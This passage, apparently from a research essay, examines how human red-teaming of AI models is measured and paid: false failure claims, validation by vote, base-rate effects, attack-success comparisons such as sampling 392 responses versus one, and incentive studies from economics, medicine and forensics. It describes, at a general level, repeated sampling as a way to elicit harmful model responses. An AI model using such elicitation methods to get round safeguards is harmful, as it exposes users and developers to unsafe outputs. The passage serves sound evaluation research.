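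Asking attackers to predict other people's reactions is a sensible way to take the emphasis off their own. But it also shows how a majority vote can reject an honest and accurate claim. Suppose an attacker correctly judges that 10% of people would find a reply unsafe, and reports it. If three people chosen at random vote on it, the chance that at least two of them object is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

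or about 3%. Even if 40% of people would object, the claim survives only 35% of the time. If those 40% are mostly the people whom the reply insults, the vote removes the very cases that an organiser might most want to know about. Xu and colleagues make a related point about their own test set. They admitted examples on the agreement of several verifiers, and note that this may miss offence to minority groups.

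The dataset's published agreement score, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for whether a message was offensive, comes from a separate task in which at least three other crowdworkers sorted messages by type of offence. It therefore doesn't measure how many of the attackers' labels other raters agreed with.

### NIST's pilot

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, ran a more recent pilot called ARIA in which red-teamers tried to make chatbots break specific rules by revealing television spoilers, suggesting meals that ignored dietary restrictions or giving false travel information. After each scenario, the red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Annotators separately read the conversations and decided whether the chatbot had violated its rules.

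NIST converted both kinds of answer to scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. For the three examples that it published, the scores were:

| Application | Red-teamers' count of successful attacks | Annotators' judgment of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 1.98 | 3.87 |
| Television guide | 3.13 | 5.40 |
| Meal planner | 1.89 | 4.24 |

The annotators' scores are higher every time, which is the opposite of what over-claiming would produce. However, the two columns measure different things. If a red-teamer makes ten attacks in a conversation and two succeed, the red-teamer correctly reports two out of ten, while an annotator who reads the conversation correctly finds a violation. The annotators also answered the question about violations only if they had already said yes to a broader question about risk. If the scores leave out the conversations where they said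 no, this would raise the scores further. The pilot scores also do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, according to *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method.

So the pilot is a reason not to assume that red-teamers always claim too much, though it doesn't show that they are too modest. It also shows that fairly narrow rules can leave annotators unable to decide. Across the pilot's different kinds of testing, annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and could not tell in another 111 cases. NIST plans to design the questionnaires and the annotation together in future to align their questions.

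### Failures that nobody claimed

In most of these projects, as in Scale AI's exercise, reviewers gave a second opinion only when an attacker claimed a failure, so nobody looked for failures that the attackers had missed. The photograph workers reported no mistake on 42,595 questions, which the validators never saw. Nie and colleagues likewise checked only the examples where the model disagreed with the writer. If the writer and the model made the same mistake, the example went into the training data with the wrong label.

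Missed failures may have been rare here, since the workers were looking hard for a failure that would let them finish. But in red-teaming for harm, an attacker can easily fail to notice that a chemical instruction is correct or that a remark is an insult in someone else's culture. Verifying every label, including the "safe" ones, gives other people a chance to find such cases, whereas checking just the claimed failures can only lower the count.

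Reviewing only claimed failures may also affect the checkers, because they will soon learn that most of the claims are real. In the photograph project, a validator could have called every answer wrong without looking and still agreed with the eventual verdict at least 86% of the time. Nothing suggests that the validators did this, but mixing a few harmless examples in with the claims would have made it easier to detect.

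None of the second opinions provides certainty. Wan and colleagues describe their own labels, all from one person, as an explicit reference and not as ground truth. They recommend that red-teaming studies state their criteria for harm and report how they chose and validated the human or automated judges who apply them. Without that information, a survival rate is hard to interpret, because a low rate could reflect either a stricter reviewer or an attacker more eager to claim failures.

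### Why the share of false claims depends on the model

Workers attacking the photograph model had more real failures to report, because that model failed on 37.7% of questions, while the language models failed on only 9.5% of examples. This difference could leave a larger share of false reports among the workers who wrote statements, even if they were no less reliable than those who asked about photographs. A second opinion did not confirm 49% of the statement writers' apparent successes, compared with 14% for the photograph workers.

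A fairer comparison uses the share of attempts without a confirmed failure that the workers had nevertheless counted as successes. This was 9.7% for the photographs (4,552 of 47,147) and 10.0% for the statements. The near match is partly luck, because the tasks and the rules for rejection differed, and the calculation assumes that the checkers were right and that the workers missed no failures. Still, it shows that two groups of attackers can make false claims at about the same rate while one appears more than three times as unreliable as the other.

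The same effect can distort a developer's record of its own progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers miss 10% of true violations and wrongly report 5% of harmless outputs as violations. They make 1,000 attacks on an old model that breaks the rules 30% of the time, and 1,000 on a new one that breaks them 2% of the time.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 300 | 20 |
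| True violations that attackers claim | 270 | 18 |
| Harmless outputs that attackers claim | 35 | 49 |
| Reported violation rate | 30.5% | 6.7% |
| Share of claims that are false | 11.5% | 73% |

The reported rate for the old model is close to the true rate, but only because 30 missed violations nearly cancel out 35 false claims. For the new model, the reported rate is more than three times too high. The true violation rate fell fifteenfold between the two models, while the reported rate fell less than fivefold. If the developer then eliminated every remaining violation, false claims would still keep the reported rate at 5%.

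The attackers make fewer grading mistakes on the new model, 51 instead of 65, but nearly all of those mistakes are now in the same direction.

Now suppose that flawless reviewers check every claim. The rates become 27% and 1.8%. Both are slightly too low, because nobody has found the missed violations, but the fifteenfold improvement is visible again. Realistic reviewers restore only part of it. If they accept 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, the rates are 25% and 2.6%, and the improvement looks about tenfold. More than a third of the surviving claims about the new model are still false. (An organiser can also correct a rate by regrading a random sample of all the verdicts, which doesn't require checking every claim.)

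Nie and colleagues' rounds show the same pattern in real data. Between the first and second rounds, the confirmed error rate fell by 56%, but the apparent error rate fell by only 44%. The share of apparent errors that the checkers rejected rose from 38% to 51%. Other things also changed, including the pay and the number of attempts allowed, so the stronger model may not fully explain the pattern. Nie and colleagues do say that error rates are useful for judging a model if annotator quality and passage difficulty stay constant.

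### When two violation rates can be compared

False claims are only one reason two violation rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the procedure measures those quantities accurately.

The first condition sounds obvious, and in medicine it would be. No one would compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after an old one. In red-teaming, however, researchers have made comparisons of this kind. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. For the new method, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and used a program to pick the most promising one for grading. For the established method, they generated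 one. If a model gives a harmful response only 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so a large part of the difference could come from the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone could elicit harmful responses. They took 160 requests from another study and gave each one to the same model 50 times, without any special attack, using a setting that makes responses more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses was judged harmful. That is nearly as high as the 88% that the best attack in the original study reached on that model, although the two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

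In human exercises too, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success, and ten give 40%. If an organiser reports the share of attackers who eventually succeeded, doubling the time limit from one exercise to the next could make an unchanged model look much less safe.

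Using the same judge for both models isn't enough to meet the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both really fail in 50% of attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected success rates based on its grades are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Their figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable outputs on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A reader who knew only the judge's accuracy couldn't tell that its grades made one system look worse than the other.

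There are practical reasons to expect such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automated judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Human attackers might also misread some models more often than others, which was a concern with the evasive answers in Anthropic's exercise.

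The requests themselves can be flawed. Among the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused was one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would consider harmful to answer. Of the ten requests about political activities, they concluded that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. These requests are the counterpart of the invalid questions in the photograph project. Even when a judge correctly finds that the model complied with such a request, the result is not evidence about safety.

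Their recommendations include defining success before the exercise and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each kind of attack. When attackers grade themselves, reporting accuracy this way would require regrading some conversations from every model in the comparison. Ganguli and colleagues' outside reviewers read transcripts from only two of the models.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming that isn't meant to produce a rate. One confirmed example is enough to show that a model can be made to reveal private data, however many of the other claims were mistaken.

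### Training on false claims

False claims also do damage when a developer trains a model on them. With the illustrative numbers above, attackers would label 67 of the new model's outputs as violations, and 49 of those labels would be wrong. DeepMind trained Sparrow's rule model on ratings of this kind, although the true error rates are unknown.

The harm from mislabeled outputs probably depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If attackers mislabel outputs at random, the wrong labels mostly blur the distinction the trained model is supposed to learn. If they keep making the same mistake, such as reporting any mention of a sum of money as financial advice, the model can learn the mistake as a rule.

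Direct evidence is scarce. Nie and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of confirmed errors and unverified data, and found the confirmed errors much more valuable. Models trained on unverified examples from the later rounds did no better than guessing. This comparison may overstate the value of checking. The researchers had sent the apparent errors to checkers, so the unverified examples were mostly ones on which the model had agreed with the writer. These may have been less useful for training partly because they were easier, and not only because some were mislabelled.

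Xu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They used their attack conversations to train a classifier that detects offensive messages, then attached it to a chatbot. Whenever the classifier flagged a message, the chatbot switched to a random topic. If false labels had made the classifier oversensitive, the chatbot would have changed the subject often in ordinary conversations. It did so in only 0.3% of its replies in those conversations, and people found it about as engaging as the version without a classifier. In a test with hostile conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55% to 94%.

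It helped the researchers that other people had verified the attackers' labels and that real failures were common, with roughly a quarter of the chatbots' replies labelled offensive. At that rate, and with the illustrative error rates above, about one claim in seven would be false even without checking. For a developer whose model fails in 2% of attacks, nearly three in four claims would be false, and collecting more conversations from the same attackers would not change the proportion.

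## Does having a stake change how people judge?

False claims of failure do the most damage when real failures are rare, so it matters whether a stake in the verdict leads people to make more of them. No known study has tested this on red-teamers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who reported die rolls for money, audited polluting factories, assessed patients in clinical trials or gave expert opinions for one side in a court case.

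Some of these people must have known that their reports were false, while others probably believed what they wrote. The two problems need different remedies, because the prospect of a check can deter people from lying but does little to correct sincere mistakes.

### Lying when nobody can check

Economists have a simple way to measure lying for money. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns money in proportion to it. The researcher cannot tell whether any single report is false, but honest reports from a large group should average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied.

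Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the average payoff from honest reports and 1 is the payoff if everybody claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Where the top payment was $1, they took home about 62 cents on average, compared with the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

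That is much more honesty than economists had traditionally assumed, but it is still enough lying to distort the reports. Suppose 100 people flip a coin and are paid only if they report heads. A score of 0.234 means that about 62 of them report heads. If everyone who saw heads reported it, about 12 of the 50 who saw tails lied, or nearly one in four. If red-teamers falsely claimed violations at that rate when testing a model that actually fails in 4% of attacks, they would report a violation rate of about 26%.

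Attackers might well lie less often about a model that rarely fails than about one that fails often. In one of their own experiments, Abeler and colleagues had participants draw from an urn and varied the share of draws that paid the higher amount. Raising that share from 10% to 60% increased the proportion of people who lied to get the higher amount by almost 30 percentage points. A winning report looks less suspicious when many people win, and the researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. A dishonest attacker may therefore hold back against a model that rarely fails. This would reduce the problem with safer models, where even a constant rate of false claims produces mostly false reports. But it would only work if attackers knew how rarely the model failed, and it gives no reason to expect fewer sincere mistakes.

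Abeler and colleagues also tested whether people lie less when somebody can find out the truth. They had a computer make and record the draw, while a double-blind procedure reassured participants that lying would have no consequences for them. Participants over-reported significantly less than when the draw was private. Red-team organisers usually have a record too, the transcript, so telling attackers that someone else may read it is an easy precaution against deliberate exaggeration.

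Some liars claimed less than the maximum. In almost every experiment with six possible outcomes, participants reported the second-highest one more often than expected by chance. An attacker exaggerating on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4 might likewise choose 3, which still counted as a success.

These averages may be unreliable. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments and estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that such percentages are noisy and depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. For example, one paper that offered people a chocolate for reporting the winning side of a coin counted as 48 experiments in the coin-flip average, because it covered 16 countries and three conditions. Counting it once would have raised the estimate from 30%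 to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues replied that the percentage of liars was not their main measure, and agreed that it is hard to estimate.

The pooled data of Abeler and colleagues include the same chocolate experiments, but these account for only about 3% of participants. Abeler and colleagues measure how much money people left unclaimed and don't claim to know how many lied. Bartoš's *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* (2024) examined 99 articles on dishonesty and found signs of many unpublished studies and a low expected rate of replication. This probably casts more doubt on claims about what makes people lie more or less, which often rest on a significant difference between two groups, than on the finding that people leave most of the possible gain unclaimed.

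### Auditors with a client to please

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested professionals rather than people playing a die-roll game in a laboratory. Heavily polluting plants there have to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The safeguards on paper were that the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and that no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

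Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a system that required them to accept a randomly chosen auditor. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random sample of the measurements. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

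Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them only just within it. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported fewer false passes under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in more honest people. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

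Much of this false reporting was probably deliberate, since an auditor who invents a reading knows that nobody measured it. The trial is strong evidence that a different arrangement can prevent such reports, but it tested all the changes together. The higher fee alone may have helped, because it paid for real measurements. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy had its own effect. An organiser who adopted only the random checks, or only the central payment, couldn't count on the same improvement.

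The auditors also had the opposite incentive from attackers who gain by finding failures, because auditors pleased their clients by finding too little. In AI, they would more closely resemble a red-teaming company that a developer selects, pays and can decline to hire again. For understanding those attackers, the more useful result is that the same auditor, in the same season, reported differently depending on who paid and who checked.

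### Assessors who know who got the treatment

Clinical trials offer evidence about bias in judgments that may be sincere. Many trials compare a new treatment with a control, such as the usual treatment, and an assessor judges how each patient is doing. Blinded assessors don't know which treatment a patient received, while unblinded assessors do and may hope or expect that the new one works.

In most trials, all the assessors are of one kind, so there is nothing to compare them with. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which both kinds had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Most of these outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The two kinds of assessor counted different numbers of treatment failures:

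| | Failures according to blinded assessors | Failures according to unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the new treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors were more optimistic about all patients, but especially about those on the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect on each trial's result using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it didn't. The odds ratio is the odds on the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. On average, unblinded assessors produced odds ratios 0.64 times as large as those from blinded assessors, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors produced an odds ratio of 0.80, for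 example, unblinded assessors would produce one of about 0.51.

A very small share of verdicts was enough to cause this bias. In the trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor typically agreed on about 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in the typical trial. The same could happen in a comparison of two AI models. Suppose each breaks a rule in 10 of 100 attacks, but the attackers have heard that the newer model is safer. They wrongly report three extra violations by the old model and overlook three by the new one. They have graded 97% of the conversations correctly, but the old model appears to fail almost twice as often, at 13% against 7%.

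Other research is less worrying. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, later compared trials that had blinded their assessors with different trials that hadn't. Their 2020 paper, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects. Similarly, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which analysed 858 trials, found that unblinded assessment made no difference on average to the estimated harms of medicines, even for subjective outcomes.

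Trials that blind their assessors may differ in many other ways from trials that don't, which weakens comparisons between them. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could have hidden an effect of blinding, though they also think blinding may matter less than people believe. They recommend keeping it as a safeguard. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concluded with moderate certainty, from comparisons within the same trials, that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. It rated the evidence from comparisons between trials as low certainty.

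Comparisons within a trial are also more like having an outsider regrade an attacker's conversations, since two people judge the same material. But they don't isolate a financial stake. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough sign of how much the assessors wanted a favourable result. They found no significant link between involvement and the size of the bias. The bias also varied widely between trials, so they advise against using the average bias to correct other results.

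As a remedy, these studies support keeping the judge from knowing which answer someone is hoping for. An organiser can hide the model's identity from attackers, as Anthropic did, but attackers still know what they were trying to make the model do, so only a different judge can start without that knowledge.

### Experts told which side had hired them

A forensic psychologist in an American court is often in a position closer to the red-teamer's, because one side has hired the psychologist and hopes for a particular opinion. Records of real cases can't show whether being hired changes the opinion, since lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two explanations by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

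The researchers first trained the experts to use two standard measures of the risk posed by sex offenders. Three weeks later, each expert met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. The lawyer told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. All of them then scored the same case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four guessed that the case was not real.

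Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the more subjective measure, a checklist for psychopathy, the gap averaged about three points. In 29% of all possible pairs of one prosecution expert and one defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Normal variation would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The effect was smaller on the other measure, which leaves less room for interpretation.

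The fee didn't depend on the scores, so the experts had no immediate financial reason to skew them. Some may still have hoped for more work, or knowingly given the lawyer the scores he seemed to want. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) summarises follow-up surveys in which experts recognised that this kind of allegiance exists but often didn't think it affected them. That is consistent with unintentional bias, though an expert who had skewed the scores on purpose would be unlikely to admit it.

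Later experiments have had mixed results. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) reports allegiance bias in three experiments with students who played expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Asking the students to consider arguments on both sides did not remove it. Another team then used the same materials and letters from the two sides and found no allegiance effect.

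Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested this again with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for an opinion. Participants rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100. The average was about 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and about 20 for those working for the defence, but ratings did not differ significantly across the three groups. Those working for the defence did rely slightly more on evidence that undermined the allegations, and this difference was statistically significant. Half the participants used a structured method to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations, but it made no significant difference. The researchers had planned for 206 participants, so they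 may have missed modest effects.

In these later experiments, each hiring letter also gave the hiring side's view of the case, so either the employer or its arguments could have influenced participants. Red-team instructions can similarly combine an assigned side with arguments for it by describing the kind of harm the attacker should look for.

Attackers are unlikely to become neutral judges just because an organiser asks them to. Discussion with the other side may not help much either. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had opposing experts write a joint report on their agreements and disagreements before testifying, but the two sides still differed by 1.87 standard deviations in how responsible they considered the defendant. This is much larger than the gap Murrie and colleagues found, probably in part because Perillo and colleagues assigned experts to the side they already favoured.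 Red-team organisers could unintentionally create a similar gap by repeatedly inviting back the people who report the most failures.

### How much of this applies to red-teamers?

Even a small bonus may bias how red-teamers grade. In the data of Abeler and colleagues, the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, yet the amount made almost no difference to how much people over-reported. This also suggests that a larger bonus wouldn't necessarily make attackers less honest. However, Gerlach and colleagues found that dishonesty does depend on the size of the reward, so the question isn't settled, and experiments on crowdwork pay are more directly relevant. Removing bonuses wouldn't be enough to prevent bias, because the forensic experts took sides even for a flat fee.

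A red-teamer may grade hundreds of conversations. In the die-roll studies, people who reported up to 50 times over-reported less than people who reported once, but these participants had little to lose by disappointing the researcher. A red-teamer who hopes to be invited to the next exercise has a reason to please the organiser, much like the Gujarat auditors, who depended on repeat business from the plants they audited. Averages over thousands of participants are also a poor guide to an exercise such as Anthropic's, where a few dozen people made most of the attacks.

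**Vague harm standards.** The die-roll results may make red-teamers look more reliable than they are when the standard for harm is vague. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 knows they are lying, which most people seem to dislike, but an attacker can call a mildly rude reply "harmful" without feeling dishonest. Several results suggest that bias grows when the standard leaves more room for judgment. The forensic experts differed more on the less standardised measure, and Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier work in which allegiance appeared particularly in ambiguous cases. The clinical trials also showed greater exaggeration for more subjective outcomes, but that difference could have been due to chance. A precise rule does not prevent deliberate lying, however. The pollution limits in Gujarat were exact numbers, and auditors still reported false passes when nobody checked.

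**Attackers who care about safety.** Motives other than money can make people more honest than the pay would suggest. Data Colada describes an experiment in which 12 Franciscan nuns rolled a die in private. Higher numbers paid more, except that a 6 paid nothing, so the profitable lie was to report a 4 or a 5. None of the nuns reported either number. If all 12 had told the truth, there was less than a 1% chance of that result, so some may have lied at their own expense.

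Wanting AI to be safe could make a red-teamer's grading more accurate or less. One person may be especially careful because a false alarm wastes a developer's time and could make the model refuse harmless questions. Another may count doubtful replies as violations, to be on the safe side. The die-roll studies can't show which is more common, since the participants who lied usually did so for their own gain and not for a cause. Someone who already considers a model dangerous may also over-claim in good faith, in which case neither a smaller bonus nor an appeal to honesty would change the verdict.

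## What do bonuses for found failures make crowdworkers do?

Bonuses can lead red-teamers to lie, but they also lead honest red-teamers to spend more time on whatever earns the bonus and less on the rest of the job. If an organiser pays for each failure, even an honest attacker has a reason to keep repeating an attack that works and to rush the grading.

### Paying for one part of a job

Economists call this a multitask problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and workers would respond to a bonus. They argued that most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others. Factory workers on a piece rate may produce more goods of lower quality or, if an inspector checks the quality, neglect the machines. Teachers whose pay depends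 on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, which the tests don't measure. Some may even cheat to raise scores. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the main version of their model, a worker divides her effort between tasks, and another minute of one task is as tiring as another minute of any other, so she spends it on the task that pays more. Suppose that a minute of looking for failures earns Ines, the invented red-teamer, an average of 20p in bonuses, while a minute of checking her verdicts earns nothing. Unless she cares about the checking for its own sake, she will skip it, and she would still skip it if the 20p fell to 5p. When an employer can't measure one of the tasks, the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus, as long as people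 do a reasonable amount of work without one.

A red-team organiser wants many failures, preferably serious ones that nobody else has found, with correct verdicts on all of them. The organiser can easily count failures, but needs a judge to assess their severity and a comparison with everyone else's failures to assess their novelty. Honest grading is the hardest to measure, because the organiser can only check a verdict by having someone else read the conversation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result implies that a bonus based on the count will produce many mild, similar failures with hasty grades.

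Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak ones. In red-teaming, this could mean a bonus for the attacker and a fixed wage for a separate judge. The argument assumes only that attackers have limited attention, so it applies even if they are honest. However, the attacker's results are easy to measure only after the judge has graded them, so if the judge is careless, the bonus rewards the wrong attacks.

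If the same person has to elicit failures and grade them, the organiser can still encourage careful grading by removing the reward for neglecting it. Paying for time, as professionals advised Anthropic's researchers to do, does this because a red-teamer no longer loses money by rereading a conversation. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a similar shift in his own work, from models narrowly focused on pay for performance to models in which firms also make extensive use of nonfinancial instruments.

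### Five ways to pay a red-teamer

Each common way of paying red-teamers rewards something different:

| Pay | What earns more money | What the red-teamer can afford to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Working longer | Finding anything |
| Fixed fee per attack | Finishing sooner | Difficult attacks and careful grading |
| Bonus per claimed failure | Reporting more failures | Whether the failures are real |
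| Bonus per validated failure | Reporting failures that validators accept | Failures that validators may not recognise |
| Prize for the best failure | Finding one outstanding failure | Ordinary failures |

Paying only for validated failures weakens the incentive to make doubtful claims but doesn't remove it. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that validators would agree that the remark about £4,000 was financial advice. If the organiser pays £2 for every claimed failure, ticking "broke the rule" earns her £2. If the organiser pays £2 only for validated failures, the same tick earns her 60p on average. She still has a financial reason to make the claim, because she loses nothing if the validators reject it.

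The organiser could deduct £1 for each rejected claim. The tick would then be worth 0.3 × £2 − 0.7 × £1, a loss of 10p on average. In general, with a bonus b and a deduction d, a claim is worth making only if the chance of acceptance is greater than

d / (b + d)

which is one in three here, and zero if there is no deduction. A deduction has a cost of its own, though, since it also discourages attackers from reporting real failures that validators often miss. In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, where raters confirmed hardly any of the reported stereotypes, anyone who had to pay for rejected claims would soon have stopped submitting such images.

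A prize for the best failure rewards severity or novelty directly if the judges look for them. *Incentivizing Creativity* (2016) reports a large laboratory experiment in which tournaments substantially increased creative output, while a higher wage given as a gift did not. Finding a new way to break a model is creative work, so a prize may well bring out more effort. The experiment is less useful for predicting whether people competing for prizes will describe their results honestly.

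### When does more money improve the work?

Paying crowdworkers more doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that MTurk workers completed more tasks when the pay was higher but did no better on each one. Workers who were paid more also thought the task should pay more, and at every pay level they thought fair pay was more than they got. However, paying by quota produced better work than paying a piece rate, for less money. The first result suggests that red-team organisers who pay more per attack will get more attacks, but not necessarily better ones.

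In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) studied when bonuses for good work succeed. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers a base rate of 50 cents each to proofread an article to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn an extra dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra dollar whatever they did, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

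Workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus, as did workers who received the dollar unconditionally. The conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it, which brought the average cost to 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

Ho and colleagues suspected that the unconditional dollar worked because MTurk workers always feel that their pay depends on performance. Whoever posts a task can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the fee and some reputation. To test this explanation, they told some workers that finding one mistake would be enough to get paid. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

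Red-teamers who earn a flat fee could have the same fear. If they suspect that the organiser will reject a conversation in which the chatbot behaved well, they have a reason to report a violation even without a bonus. The organiser can remove this pressure by saying clearly that unsuccessful attacks are acceptable, but the proofreading result suggests that some people would then try less hard.

In further experiments, Ho and colleagues found that a 5-cent bonus made no noticeable difference, while bonuses of 50 cents and a dollar did. They also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on fifty IQ-test questions when offered a very small bonus than when offered none. It mattered little whether workers had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes to earn the bonus, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of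 reach and gave up. A prize that only one red-teamer can win might discourage the weaker ones in the same way.

A bonus also helped when workers had to spot differences between pairs of pictures, but had little or no effect when they copied out handwriting or transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. Workers who spent longer did better in proofreading and in comparing pictures, but not in the other two tasks. Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. In the audio task they got only 75%, yet none of three different bonus targets helped. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus can improve quality only if extra effort does. They suggest first running a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether people who take longer produce better work.

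A red-team organiser would need to check separately whether bonuses improve attacking and whether they improve grading. A bonus may lead a grader to reread a long conversation and notice a detail they missed. But it won't improve the grading of someone who doesn't know enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from nonsense.

The proofreading experiment mainly measured how many real mistakes workers found, so it doesn't show whether the bonus also led them to report correctly spelled words as mistakes. In red-teaming, a bonus that increased both real and false claims of failure would look like a success until somebody checked the claims.

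Higher pay can even coincide with worse judgment. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment in which higher pay had "an adverse impact on labelling accuracy" among crowdworkers analysing information about disasters. The researchers had trouble recruiting enough participants, so this result is weaker evidence than those of Ho and colleagues.

### Paying for judgment

Paying people for correct answers is harder when they judge whether a reply is harmful than when they look for misspelled words, because there is often no right answer that the organiser knows in advance. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen ways of motivating MTurk workers to rate material accurately in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. Chen's slides, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, list many of them. Some used only words, such as a warning that the researchers would review the answers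 or an appeal to do the right thing. Others involved money, including rewards for accuracy, penalties for disagreeing with other workers and bets on one's own answers.

Two schemes raised accuracy most. One penalised workers for disagreeing with other workers. The other, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, linked pay to how well workers predicted others' answers. According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), each scheme added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. The social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect.

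Direct rewards for accuracy did not clearly help either, but Ho and colleagues point out that the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base payment. Their results suggest this was too little for workers to care about.

Shaw and colleagues' finding is a reason not to rely only on warning attackers that someone may reread their transcripts. The comparison isn't exact, because these raters had nothing to gain from one wrong answer over another, whereas the warning is meant to deter attackers from exaggerating deliberately. Auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial did report more truthfully, but the engineers actually came back to check.

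Penalising raters for disagreement would be risky in red-teaming, because a rater who was the only one to recognise a racist stereotype in a picture of a meal would lose money for knowing more than the others. Asking raters to predict other people's judgements, as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project did, is less of a problem in principle, because they can say that they consider a picture harmful and also that most people won't.

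### Rewarding failures that a model does not expect

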